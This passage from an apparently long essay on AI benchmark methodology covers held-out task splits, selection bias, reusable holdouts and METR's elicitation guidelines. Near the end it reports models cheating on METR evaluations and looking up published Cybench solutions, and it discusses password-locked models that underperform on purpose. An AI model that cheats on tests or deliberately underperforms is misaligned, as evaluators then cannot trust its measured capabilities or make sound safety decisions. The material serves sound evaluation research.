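This is smaller than the error from 27 held-out tasks if b is below 7.9 points, and smaller than the error from 18 if b is below 10.3. By the formula for equally good candidates, picking the best of ten whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 inflates a score on 89 tasks by 5.7 points. With that much inflation, the biased score on all 89 tasks would usually be closer to the truth than an unbiased score on 18 or 27 held-out tasks.

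This is a real argument against holding out tasks on very small benchmarks, but it depends on knowing that b is small. An evaluator can estimate the part of the bias due to luck, but the part due to overfitting could be almost any size, and measuring it requires tasks that the search did not use. The usual error bars are also wrong. In the example with ten candidates, an ordinary 95% interval around the winner's score would contain its true accuracy only about 86% of the time.

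Averaging over many evaluations also reduces noise but not bias. For the average of ten benchmarks of this size, with 27 held-out tasks in each, the standard error falls to 3 points. If each score instead comes from the tasks used for tuning, the average is still 5.7 points too high.

Noise in a small held-out set can make a model look less capable than it is, which is dangerous when the score informs a safety decision. Suppose a developer has promised extra precautions for any model that can solve at least half of a class of tasks. A model that can solve 60% of them would score below half on 18 held-out tasks about 13% of the time, compared with 3% for an unbiased score on 89 tasks. The evaluator should therefore also report the development score and the size of both sets, and should not treat one low score on 18 tasks as reassurance.

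### A development set too small to choose with

Moving tasks from the development set to the held-out set makes the final score more precise, but moving too many leaves the evaluator unable to choose between candidates. In the August 2026 study *More Debate, Same Evidence*, for example, two sets of prompts tied on 24 examples.

The study used a panel of three agents, all running the same model, to judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. One agent acted as a skeptic, one as an advocate and one as a subject expert. An optimiser revised their prompts one agent at a time, in different orders.

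| Prompts | 24 development examples | 120 held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 62.5% | 53.3% |
| Skeptic revised first | 66.7% | 59.2% |
| Subject expert revised first | 66.7% | 50.8% |

On the 24 development examples, each search appeared to have gained one example, so an evaluator with only those results would have had no basis for choosing between the skeptic-first and expert-first prompts. On the held-out set, the skeptic-first prompts got right every example the starting prompts did, plus seven more, while the expert-first prompts did slightly worse than the starting prompts.

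The held-out comparison isn't conclusive either. Repeated runs of the unchanged starting prompts differed by about 3.3 points on 120 examples. The study also compared seven alternatives with the starting prompts on this set, so the winner's 59.2% has some selection bias too. The gain's p-value is 0.016 before correcting for the seven comparisons and about 0.11 after. On a second set of 120 examples, the skeptic-first prompts gained 5.0 points, which makes a real improvement more likely.

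A small set of tasks can fail to show which of two prompts is better. Suppose one prompt is truly 8 percentage points better than another, and the two give different results on 20% of tasks, so only the better prompt succeeds on 14% of tasks and only the worse one on 6%. On a set of 24 tasks, the better prompt will score higher about 75% of the time, the two will tie about 13% of the time, and the worse prompt will score higher about 12% of the time.

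The next table applies this to a benchmark of 89 tasks, with three set aside for exploration.

| Tuning tasks | Held-out tasks | Chance that the better prompt scores higher in tuning | Standard error of the final score at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 18 | 91% | 11.5 points |
| 59 | 27 | 89% | 9.4 points |
| 41 | 45 | 84% | 7.3 points |
| 24 | 62 | 75% | 6.2 points |

Cutting the tuning set from 68 tasks to 41 makes the choice of prompt a little less reliable but the final score much more precise. On a benchmark this small, an even split therefore looks better than the recommended one, at least when the evaluator is choosing between a few quite different prompts. The evaluator needs more tuning tasks if the prompts differ less or there are more of them. A reviser who learns by reading failures also needs more, since 41 tasks will show fewer kinds of failure than 68.

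Prompt searches in practice often use few tuning tasks. Lumer and colleagues used 24 tasks for writing prompts and 24 for choosing between them, partly because the company Decagon had reported that the optimiser GEPA works best with roughly 20 to 100 examples. They held out another 500 tasks, so development tasks made up 9% of the total, almost the reverse of the International Network's proportions. Scoring the starting and final prompts on the held-out set took 1,000 runs, about four times as many as the search used.

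### Splitting by topic or task family

The simplest way to divide tasks is at random. This makes the two sets similar on average, but it also puts closely related tasks in both. If several questions come from the same article, a prompt containing the answer to a tuning question may help with a held-out one. That help would then be counted as success on new tasks.

Lumer and colleagues avoided this in their October 2026 study of a research agent. They grouped questions by source article and assigned each group whole to one set, filling the held-out set first, then validation, then training. The 24 training tasks covered 12 topics and the 24 validation tasks another 12. The 500 held-out tasks covered 254 topics not used in optimisation.

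Average reward on those tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). Reward went up on 287 tasks, down on 147 and stayed the same on 66, so many individual reports got worse despite the clear average improvement. Two further searches with different random seeds gained 0.130 and 0.112 on the same tasks.

The validation score had risen by 0.202, about 2.6 times the held-out gain. A score on 24 of these tasks has a standard error of about 0.06, compared with 0.013 for 500 tasks. Across the three searches, the validation gain exceeded the held-out gain by 0.034 to 0.160, so a single search gives a poor estimate of how much the validation gain overstates the improvement.

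Lumer and colleagues also tested the same prompts on 96 new questions about the 12 training articles. The gain was 0.112, compared with 0.079 on unseen topics. This is consistent with familiar topics inflating a tuned prompt's gain, but the difference of 0.033 is only about one standard error if the gains vary as much from question to question as they did in the main test. Splitting by topic was a sensible precaution, but there is little evidence that it changed the result here.

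A split by topic can also make one set harder than the other, so the evaluator needs to score the starting configuration on both. The starting prompts scored 0.672 on the validation tasks and 0.702 on the held-out tasks, so the held-out tasks were slightly easier for them. The winner scored 0.093 lower on the held-out tasks than on the validation tasks, but its gain over the starting prompts was 0.123 smaller. The drop in gain is the better measure of how much the validation results overstated the improvement.

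The best way to split tasks depends on which patterns a search might pick up. In the example of the prompt that told the model to look in backup folders, splitting by task writer would have been useful because the hiding place was one writer's preference. Tasks can also be grouped by the program they use or the code repository they come from. No split removes an artefact that is present throughout the benchmark, such as the telltale answer option in LiveMath.

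Tasks from one family also tend to succeed or fail together, which makes a held-out set less informative than its size suggests. If each family has m tasks and the results within a family have a correlation of r, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r.

If an evaluator holds out three families of nine tasks each, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 2.6 times what it would be with independent tasks. At 60% accuracy, the standard error rises from 9.4 points to 15.2. This correlation was a small problem for Lumer and colleagues, who had about two tasks per topic, although they calculated their interval as if all 500 tasks were independent. On a benchmark with only a few families, the result may depend mainly on which ones the evaluator holds out.

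The opposite approach is to include every family in the held-out set. *More Debate, Same Evidence* took 20 held-out examples from each of its six datasets, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Taking the same number from each dataset keeps one unusually hard dataset from dominating the score. This approach is right if people will use the system on those six kinds of material, but it can't show how the prompts would do on other kinds.

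### Using scarce tasks more than once

If there are too few tasks for a good split, an evaluator can make several splits and average the results. In the standard version, called cross-validation, the evaluator divides 89 tasks into five groups of about 18, tunes on four groups and scores the result on the fifth. The evaluator repeats this until each group has been left out once, so every task is scored once with a configuration that was not tuned on it. The average can be nearly as precise as a score on all 89 tasks.

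In five-fold cross-validation, the evaluator has to run the whole search five times and ends up with five different configurations. The average score measures how well the tuning method works, not how well any one configuration performs. Cross-validation is also unsuitable for revision by hand, because a person who has read the failures in one group of tasks can't forget them before the next round.

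*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (May 2026) presents a method called SIREN, which takes less computation because it repeats only the final choice. It still needs a pool of tasks that the tuner has not used, but the same pool can be used both to choose between finalists and to measure the result, which would normally require separate validation and held-out sets.

The procedure works as follows:

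1. The evaluator runs the tuner with a fixed budget, keeps a shortlist of its candidates and freezes it. Nobody may add or edit a candidate after this point.
2. The evaluator runs every candidate on the separate pool.
3. The evaluator divides the pool at random into a scoring part and a held-out part. In the experiments, each was half the pool.
4. The scores on the first part determine a weight for each candidate. A higher score gives a larger weight.
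5. The evaluator multiplies each candidate's score on the held-out part by its weight and adds up the results.
6. The evaluator repeats steps 3 to 5 with new random splits, ten in the experiments, and averages the ten totals.

If candidate k scores s_k on the scoring part, its weight is

q_k = exp(s_k/τ) / Σ exp(s_j/τ),

where the sum runs over all candidates and τ controls how strongly the weights favor the leader. One can think of q_k as the probability of deploying candidate k.

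The last stage is a bootstrap, which estimates how much the result would change with a different sample of tasks. A task can affect the result through the candidates' held-out scores and through the weights. The evaluator calculates each task's total effect, multiplies its deviation from the average effect by a random number from a normal distribution, and averages over the tasks. Repeating this 2,000 times gives a spread of values from which to form a confidence interval, and doesn't require running the tuner again.

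The method uses weights because picking only the top scorer can make the interval unreliable when candidates are nearly tied. One extra success can switch the choice, while the mathematics behind the interval requires a selection rule that changes smoothly. In simulations, intervals for the top-scorer rule contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time near ties. With smooth weights, they contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

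### What SIREN measures

The quantity that motivates the method is the expected score, on a fresh task, of whatever a tuner returns when it has a given budget. If D is the development sample, â(B; D) the configuration that the tuner returns with budget B, and μ(W, a) the average score of configuration a on task W, this quantity is

θ(B) = E[μ(W_new, â(B; D))].

The average is over development samples, the tuner's randomness and new tasks. It measures how good a configuration someone should expect from a given amount of tuning.

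SIREN's guarantee is narrower, covering only the weighted average of the candidates' scores on a fixed shortlist. Running the tuner again would produce a different shortlist, and the interval does not include that variation. The variation can be substantial, as shown by the three searches by Lumer and colleagues, whose held-out gains ranged from 0.079 to 0.130.

The weights also make a difference, because the experiments set τ to 1 and measured scores on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the weights almost equal. If three candidates score 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 on the scoring part, their weights are 37%, 33% and 30%. If they then score 0.66, 0.61 and 0.52 on the held-out part, SIREN gives about 0.60, but an evaluator who intends to use the best candidate wants that candidate's score, 0.66. A much smaller τ would bring the result closer to 0.66 but would also bring back the problem with near ties.

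This affects how to read the results on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice benchmark that Viakhirev and colleagues also used. The study tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions, using random search and the prompt-optimisation framework DSPy. Each tuner ran on each model with four budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), giving 44 cases for each subject and tuner. The table shows the average distance between each method's estimate and the reference value over the 44 cases, in percentage points.

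| Subject and tuner | Best score on the whole pool | Winner scored on one held-out half | Winner scored on held-out halves, ten splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

SIREN also matched the reference in 167 of 176 cases on whether tuning had beaten the default configuration, while the best score on the whole pool matched it in only 109.

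These comparisons make SIREN look better than they should, because the reference comes from applying SIREN's own weighting rule to 100,000 random splits of the same scores. Ten splits give nearly the same result as 100,000, so ten are enough, but this doesn't show that the estimate predicts performance on new tasks. The study acknowledges that the other methods' differences from the reference combine estimation error with the effect of using a different selection rule.

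The table can be used to roughly separate the two. The first and third columns both use the top scorer, but only the third measures it on tasks that weren't used to choose it. They differ by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is about as much as the winner's curse can explain. With random search, most of the remaining gap from the reference is probably there because the best candidate really was better than the weighted average of the shortlist.

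The choice of rule can reverse the conclusion about whether tuning helped. In one mathematics case, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% in its default configuration. SIREN put the result of tuning with DSPy and a budget of 1.5 million tokens at 19.3%, which suggested that tuning did slight harm. But choosing the top scorer on one half of the tasks and measuring it on the other half gave an average of 21.1% over ten splits. This second figure is the relevant one for someone who will deploy the top scorer, and it suggests that tuning helped.

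SIREN is therefore best suited to comparing tuners or budgets with a proper margin of error. For an evaluator who wants to report one chosen configuration, a single untouched held-out set is simpler and measures that configuration's performance directly. SIREN is also least dependable when there are few tasks, because its guarantee holds for large samples of independent tasks. A pool of 27 agent tasks from a few families is small, and the tasks are not independent. Running five finalists on that pool would take 135 task runs, and each split would leave only 13 or 14 tasks for choosing between them.

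## How long does a held-out set stay held out?

A new held-out set gives an unbiased score for the first configuration an evaluator runs on it. That score can then influence what the evaluator does. In the larger invented project, for example, the evaluator went back to work after seeing a disappointing total on the 100 held-out tasks.

The same thing happens between teams. When teams publish scaffolds with their benchmark scores, others copy the ones that scored well. A newcomer who starts from a popular scaffold and runs the benchmark only once still inherits choices that earlier scores on the same tasks helped shape. To know how far a task set is still held out, one would have to count every team's runs on it, and usually nobody can.

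### A guarantee for configurations fixed in advance

Suppose an evaluator writes N configurations before seeing any results, then runs them all on the same n held-out tasks. For one configuration, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of the score missing the true success rate by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the N scores misses by that much is at most N times larger, as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, set out. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives

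ε = √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)).

With probability at least 1−δ, all N scores are within ε of their true values. For 100 configurations and δ = 0.05, ln(2N/δ) is 8.29, so ε is about 29 percentage points with 50 tasks and 2.9 points with 5,000.

The limit grows slowly with the number of configurations. With 50 tasks, it is 19 points for one configuration and 36 points for 10,000. If people could rely on this formula, a benchmark with thousands of tasks could be reused almost indefinitely.

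### Why revision breaks the guarantee

The formula assumes that nobody used results from the held-out tasks to write the configurations. The study of what happens when that assumption fails is called adaptive data analysis, and it began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows how badly the formula can fail. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. A contestant submits 1,000 random answer sheets, keeps the half that scored above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The kept sheets average only about 51.3%, but their small advantages add up, and the combined sheet scores about 71%. It would score 50% on new questions because its answers are guesses. The test score is therefore off by 21 points, while the formula would have limited the error to 7.3 points for 1,001 sheets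 fixed in advance.

With k submissions, the error from this attack grows roughly as √(k/n), while the limit for configurations fixed in advance grows as √(ln k/n).

Large errors can also arise without any attempt to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples with random labels, so no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new data. Their simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%.

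Dwork and colleagues also extend the guarantee to adaptive choices. If b bits can describe everything the analyst has learned from the held-out set, the analyst can be in at most 2ᵇ different situations. N in the formula then becomes the number of configurations the analyst could have written across those situations. The table applies this to ten configurations written one after another, with δ = 0.05.

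| What the reviser learns after each run | Limit with 50 tasks | Limit with 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 24 points | 2.4 points |
| Whether the score passed a fixed mark | 33 points | 3.3 points |
| The exact total | 63 points | 9.0 points |
| The result on every task | No useful limit | No useful limit |

These are worst cases, and a reviser acting in good faith will usually do much less damage. Still, the table shows how much the type of feedback matters. A list of passes and failures on 50 tasks can carry up to 50 bits, about as much as nine exact total scores, and transcripts can carry far more.

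### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a program called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the held-out set. The analyst can study the training set freely (in elicitation, this would be the development set) but can only submit questions about the held-out set to the program. For each configuration, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the average score on both sets.
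2. It compares the difference with a threshold, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two scores are close.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out score with some noise added, and deducts one from a budget B.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1−β, every answer is within τ of the truth until the analyst has overfitted the training set B times. For m questions, this requires a held-out set with a size on the order of

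(ln(m/β)/τ²) · min{B, √(B·ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as B grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the classifier from overfitting the held-out set.

The theorem's constants make it useless for small benchmarks. For 100 questions, a tolerance of 10 points, β = 0.05 and a budget of one, it requires about 1.4 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 examples and looser settings. But even its 4-point threshold would be impractical with 50 development tasks and 50 held-out tasks. At a true success rate of 40%, the scores on the two sets would differ by more than 4 points over half the time by chance, and these false alarms would soon use up the budget.

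### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for contests, where the organisers mainly need an accurate score for the best entry so far. If a new entry beats the previous best score by more than a margin η, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise, it shows the old best score again, so the contestant doesn't learn how far the entry fell short.

Scores range from 0 to 1, so the record can improve by the margin η only about 1/η times, and contestants learn little from entries that don't improve it. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable η, the error in the best published score after k entries is at most on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) with high probability. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(ln k/n).

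For 100 entries and 5,000 tasks, the theorem's explicit bound is about 20 points. With only 50 tasks, it is close to 100 points, which is too large to be informative.

A second version needs no preset margin. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two entries' scores. If two configurations get different results on 10 of 50 tasks, the new one must solve at least four more tasks than the old one. Blum and Hardt ran this version on 1,785 entries from a real contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle.

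Hu and Tang found that strict acceptance rules can slow a search by rejecting good revisions. The Ladder need not slow the search if the evaluator uses it only on the held-out set and keeps searching freely on the development tasks.

The Ladder is weaker when contestants can pool what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant has M accounts, keeping the error below ε requires on the order of M/ε³ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Teams that read one another's published scores are in much the same position as a participant with several accounts.

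### Little overfitting on ImageNet and Kaggle

The best evidence that reuse does much less harm in practice comes from 2019 work on image classifiers and prediction contests, which predates language-model agents.

By 2019, researchers had tuned classifiers on two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

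The pattern across models suggests that something other than overfitting caused the drop. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and the better, generally newer models lost slightly less. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, ImageNet accuracies returned almost to their original levels.

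Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle splits the test examples into a public part, which sets the scores contestants see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. In most contests the split is random, so harder private examples can't explain a gap between the two scores. Roelofs and colleagues found little or no overfitting, and even among top entries the effect was typically less than one point of accuracy. They question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable.

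Results from later work on automatic tuning are more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches over training settings and found that about 60% of them showed no overtuning, a form of overfitting to the validation score.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) offer one explanation in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*: models tend to make the same mistakes. Among the 66 ImageNet models they compared, two models were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Chance therefore tends to raise or lower similar models' scores together, which reduces the winner's curse, the bias from picking the highest score. By accounting for this similarity, they could guarantee accurate scores for about four times as many models as the standard calculation allows.

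Blum and Hardt suggest another explanation. Researchers may check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, in which case they are already following something like the Ladder.

### Do these findings apply to agent benchmarks?

The 2019 results are good evidence against discarding every test set after one use, but weak evidence about agent benchmarks, mainly because agent benchmarks are much smaller. ImageNet scores came from 50,000 images, and a score on 50 tasks has about 30 times as much random error, all of which a search can exploit. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) finds little cause for concern when the test set has at least ten thousand examples, as was typical in machine learning, and the models were designed without looking at it.

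The exceptions on Kaggle were often small contests. Roelofs and colleagues list one with 400 public and 100 private test examples and another with 209 of each, and name the small test sets as the likely cause of the gaps. Even these sets are several times larger than the 34 held-out tasks that Wang and colleagues used for Terminal-Bench. (In sets this small, a gap between the two scores can also be plain chance.)

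Model similarity probably helps agent benchmarks too, since two versions of a scaffold around the same model will often succeed on the same tasks. But an agent's results vary from run to run. If two runs of an unchanged scaffold have different outcomes on 20% of tasks, two different versions will rarely have the same outcome on more than 80%.

Agent developers also tend to get more feedback. Kaggle contestants saw only a total score on the public part of the test set, never the correct answers. Agent developers can often read the transcript of every failure and add code to handle it, and Ding and colleagues found a scaffold that had replaced the model entirely with rules. Someone who adjusts an image classifier's training settings based on a total score has no comparable way to store the answers.

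The direct test would be to repeat the ImageNet study for agents, by writing new tasks with the original procedure and running both old and recent scaffolds on them. If the recent scaffolds' scores fell more from the original tasks to the new ones, that would suggest that years of reuse had inflated their scores. The test needs both old and recent scaffolds because a lower score from the newest one alone could just mean that the new tasks were harder.

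### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena scores models by having users enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers could test many variants privately and publish only the best. It counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, all before the release of Meta's Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Including the leaderboard for image tasks raised Meta's total to 43. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the provider with 27 variants then published one model, which took second place.

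Singh and colleagues tested the advantage by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points, although a summary elsewhere in the paper gives about 100 points for only 10 variants. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

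In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It also points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, and that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows.

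The overlap shows that chance could explain the difference between the copies' scores, but a developer who picks the best of many variants benefits from this kind of chance difference. The margins for the copies were about ±21 points. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high. LMArena's lower estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points. Most of the disagreement about luck is therefore about how precise the scores are when the developer chooses, which depends on the number of votes.

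New votes can correct an inflated score, a remedy that a fixed set of tasks lacks. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 unbiased votes cut the excess roughly in half. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark its model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

New votes don't correct for a model that has learned what Arena users like. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the live leaderboard.

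### Making a held-out set last

Evaluators can sequester the tasks by keeping them on a system that developers cannot read. NIST launched a programme of this kind, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Under its road map (NIST, 2026), data providers contribute unpublished datasets, model providers submit models for testing, and NIST then publishes scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme's home page, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, lists three initial tasks, which involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

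The programme's stated purpose is to keep test data out of models' training data. Sequestering the test data also stops developers from reading the tasks and writing rules for them. But a developer who can resubmit still learns something from each score, and the road map doesn't mention a limit on submissions. NIST's *AITE FAQ* also warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks while the programme has so few of them.

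Capping submissions deals with this more directly. With exact totals on 50 tasks, allowing three submissions instead of ten lowers the worst-case limit from 63 points to 34. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena allow each developer perhaps three private variants at a time and publish every score.

Kaggle also rounds its scores, but to five decimal places, which is far too fine to help. Blum and Hardt's attack still works if the rounding error is below about 1/√n, which is 14 percentage points for 50 tasks. On a small benchmark, reporting only whether a score passed a mark set in advance is more useful than rounding. But a developer who sees only "fail" can't tell a weak model from a broken tool.

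New tasks are the most dependable defence, but often the most expensive. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning the old one into a validation set after each round. An evaluator should also rerun earlier configurations on each new set, in case the new set is harder.

An evaluator who can't write more tasks can split the existing ones. The evaluator with 100 held-out tasks could have used 50 for the progress check and saved the other 50 for the end. At a success rate of 40%, the standard error of the final score would have risen from 4.9 points to 6.9, but that score would have come from tasks not used in the decision to continue.

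## When may an evaluator tune or repair on the test tasks?

Some failures on held-out tasks have nothing to do with the model's ability. A tool may crash, or the scoring program may reject a correct answer because of a stray space. Leaving these faults unrepaired makes the score too low, but if the evaluator repairs whatever looks wrong, the held-out set gradually becomes a development set.

In March 2024, METR published guidelines on which repairs an evaluator may make, assuming a development set and a separate test set. The goal is a test score that reflects what the model could do with a plausible amount of further work, without the evaluator doing all of that work first. METR also considered that a developer might adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in an evaluation, which is harder to get away with if the evaluator is actively trying to raise the score.

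### Spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs

The evaluator first makes sure the model has had basic training in following instructions and using tools, and gives it the best available scaffold. METR then sorts the remaining failures by how easy they would be to fix.

A spurious failure has little to do with ability, and a small fix for it would work on almost any task. Bugs are always spurious failures, as are refusals and habits such as waiting for approval from a user who does not exist. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot the mistake, and it should recur in the same direction. A real failure has no obvious fix. A trade-off has an easy fix for the task at hand, but that fix may hurt performance on other tasks.

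Suppose an agent solves 15 of 30 test tasks (an invented example). The other 15 might look like this.

| Kind of failure | What went wrong | Tasks | Repair on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model stopped to ask for approval, though no user was there | 4 | Yes |
| Trade-off | The model checked every step so carefully that it ran out of budget | 5 | Only if the evaluator decided during development to repair this fault |
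| Real | The model misunderstood a statistical concept | 6 | No |

METR allows the evaluator to fix the fault and rerun the task, patch the fault and continue the run, or count the run as a success. These options can give different scores. The original score is 50%. Counting the four spurious failures as successes raises it to 63%, while rerunning them might produce three successes and a score of 60%. Patching the trade-offs as well could raise the score to 80%. Readers therefore need the original score and the number of repairs as well as the final score.

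Spurious failures are easiest to tell from real ones when the model lacks knowledge. The failure is spurious if a short text in the prompt would help on every task, such as today's date or an explanation of the tools, and real if the model needed a hint about particular tasks. An evaluator who sees test failures caused by files in backup folders therefore may not add a line about backup folders to the prompt. METR applies similar reasoning to a browsing tool that cannot display one website properly. Although this looks like a bug, METR treats it as a weakness of the agent because special code for one site is an easy way to overfit.

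### When development may stop, and how others can check

On the development set, the evaluator looks for the most important causes of failure, works on them and runs the tasks again. Development may end once the evaluator has repaired every spurious failure and has addressed either all the other major types or the five biggest causes, if new types keep emerging. A real failure counts as addressed once the evaluator has tried in good faith to fix it, even if the attempt didn't succeed.

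Under this rule, evaluators count types of failure, not iterations. One type might take a single revision and another twenty, so two evaluators could follow the rule and report very different iteration counts. METR accepts that another team trying 100 strategies might still find one with large gains.

A third party can check the work by reading transcripts from the test set. Each run counted as a failure needs a summary of what happened. The reviewer looks at whether the failure was real or a trade-off, and at whether one of these was true:

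- It did not appear on the development set.
- It was real, and the evaluators had tried to fix it there without success.
- It was a trade-off, and their fix did not carry over.
- It remained after they had dealt with the five biggest causes.

Under METR's wording, a failure qualifies if it meets either condition. A reviewer who wants to know whether the evaluators did the development work should therefore require both.

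The main sign of overfitting is a much higher score on the development set than on the test set, especially if the agent also fails in different ways on the two. In that case, METR suggests testing a version less closely fitted to the development tasks to see whether overfitting is lowering the test score. Results on individual tasks can also be warning signs. If an agent's scores on the same task vary widely, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, the cause may be ambiguous instructions or an occasional crash. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and successes on very hard ones may be lucky guesses.

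METR also proposes testing the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which is trained to perform below its full ability unless given a password. If the elicitation works well, the model's final score should be the same as it would be without the lock.

METR proposed all of this without having carried out a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as described, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The guidelines belong to METR's *Resources*, a collection labelled version 0.1. METR estimates that a small, experienced team could do the elicitation within a month, and warns that misclassified failures can push the score in either direction. METR's current overview, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, focuses on evidence from inside AI companies and does not mention the 2024 guidelines.

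### Repairs usually raise the score

Rerunning only failed tasks gives the agent a second chance at them. Suppose the agent solves a task half the time, and the evaluator makes a repair that has no effect on that task. Rerunning the task after a failure raises the chance of recording a success from 50% to 75%. To avoid this, the evaluator can rerun every task after the repair, or at least every task where the fault appeared, whether or not the agent solved it the first time.

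METR faced a related problem in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its main measure was the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR reviewed failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required abilities the agent had not been given. Dropping them raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure highly biased, because it had reviewed only failures, and kept the lower figure as its main result.

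Some successes are spurious too. On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 looked up a published solution online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. The 2024 guidelines are stricter about correcting spurious successes than about correcting failures, because a developer could make a dangerous model look safe by declaring its successes invalid. They recommend altering and rerunning a task only if its code has a clear bug or people now find it much easier than before.

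METR has since had to deal with models that cheat. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it reviewed 27 suspicious runs out of 385 and marked 14 as failures, which lowered the estimated time horizon by about an hour. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended heavily on how cheating attempts were scored. METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours when it counted them as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of the three a robust measurement.

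A narrower rule, which leaves less to judgement, is to rerun attempts that crashed but never attempts with wrong answers. Starace (2026) followed this rule in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, which compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of tasks for general assistants. The results still depended on how crashes were treated. A software defect affected mainly the two more elaborate scaffolds. On the harder tasks, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffold was 14 percentage points when the affected runs were counted as failures and 28 points when they were excluded. On the easier tasks, excluding them shrank the gap from 13 points to 3.

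### Which tasks evaluators have used for tuning

METR's 2024 study of post-training improvements kept tuning separate from measurement. METR's regular task suite had informed its work on scaffolds, so it measured the scaffolds on 195 other tasks and removed any that turned out not to be fully held out. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 had raised the success rate by 26 points. METR's better tools, prompts and selection among possible actions raised it another 8 points, from 30% to 38%, but this second gain was not statistically significant.

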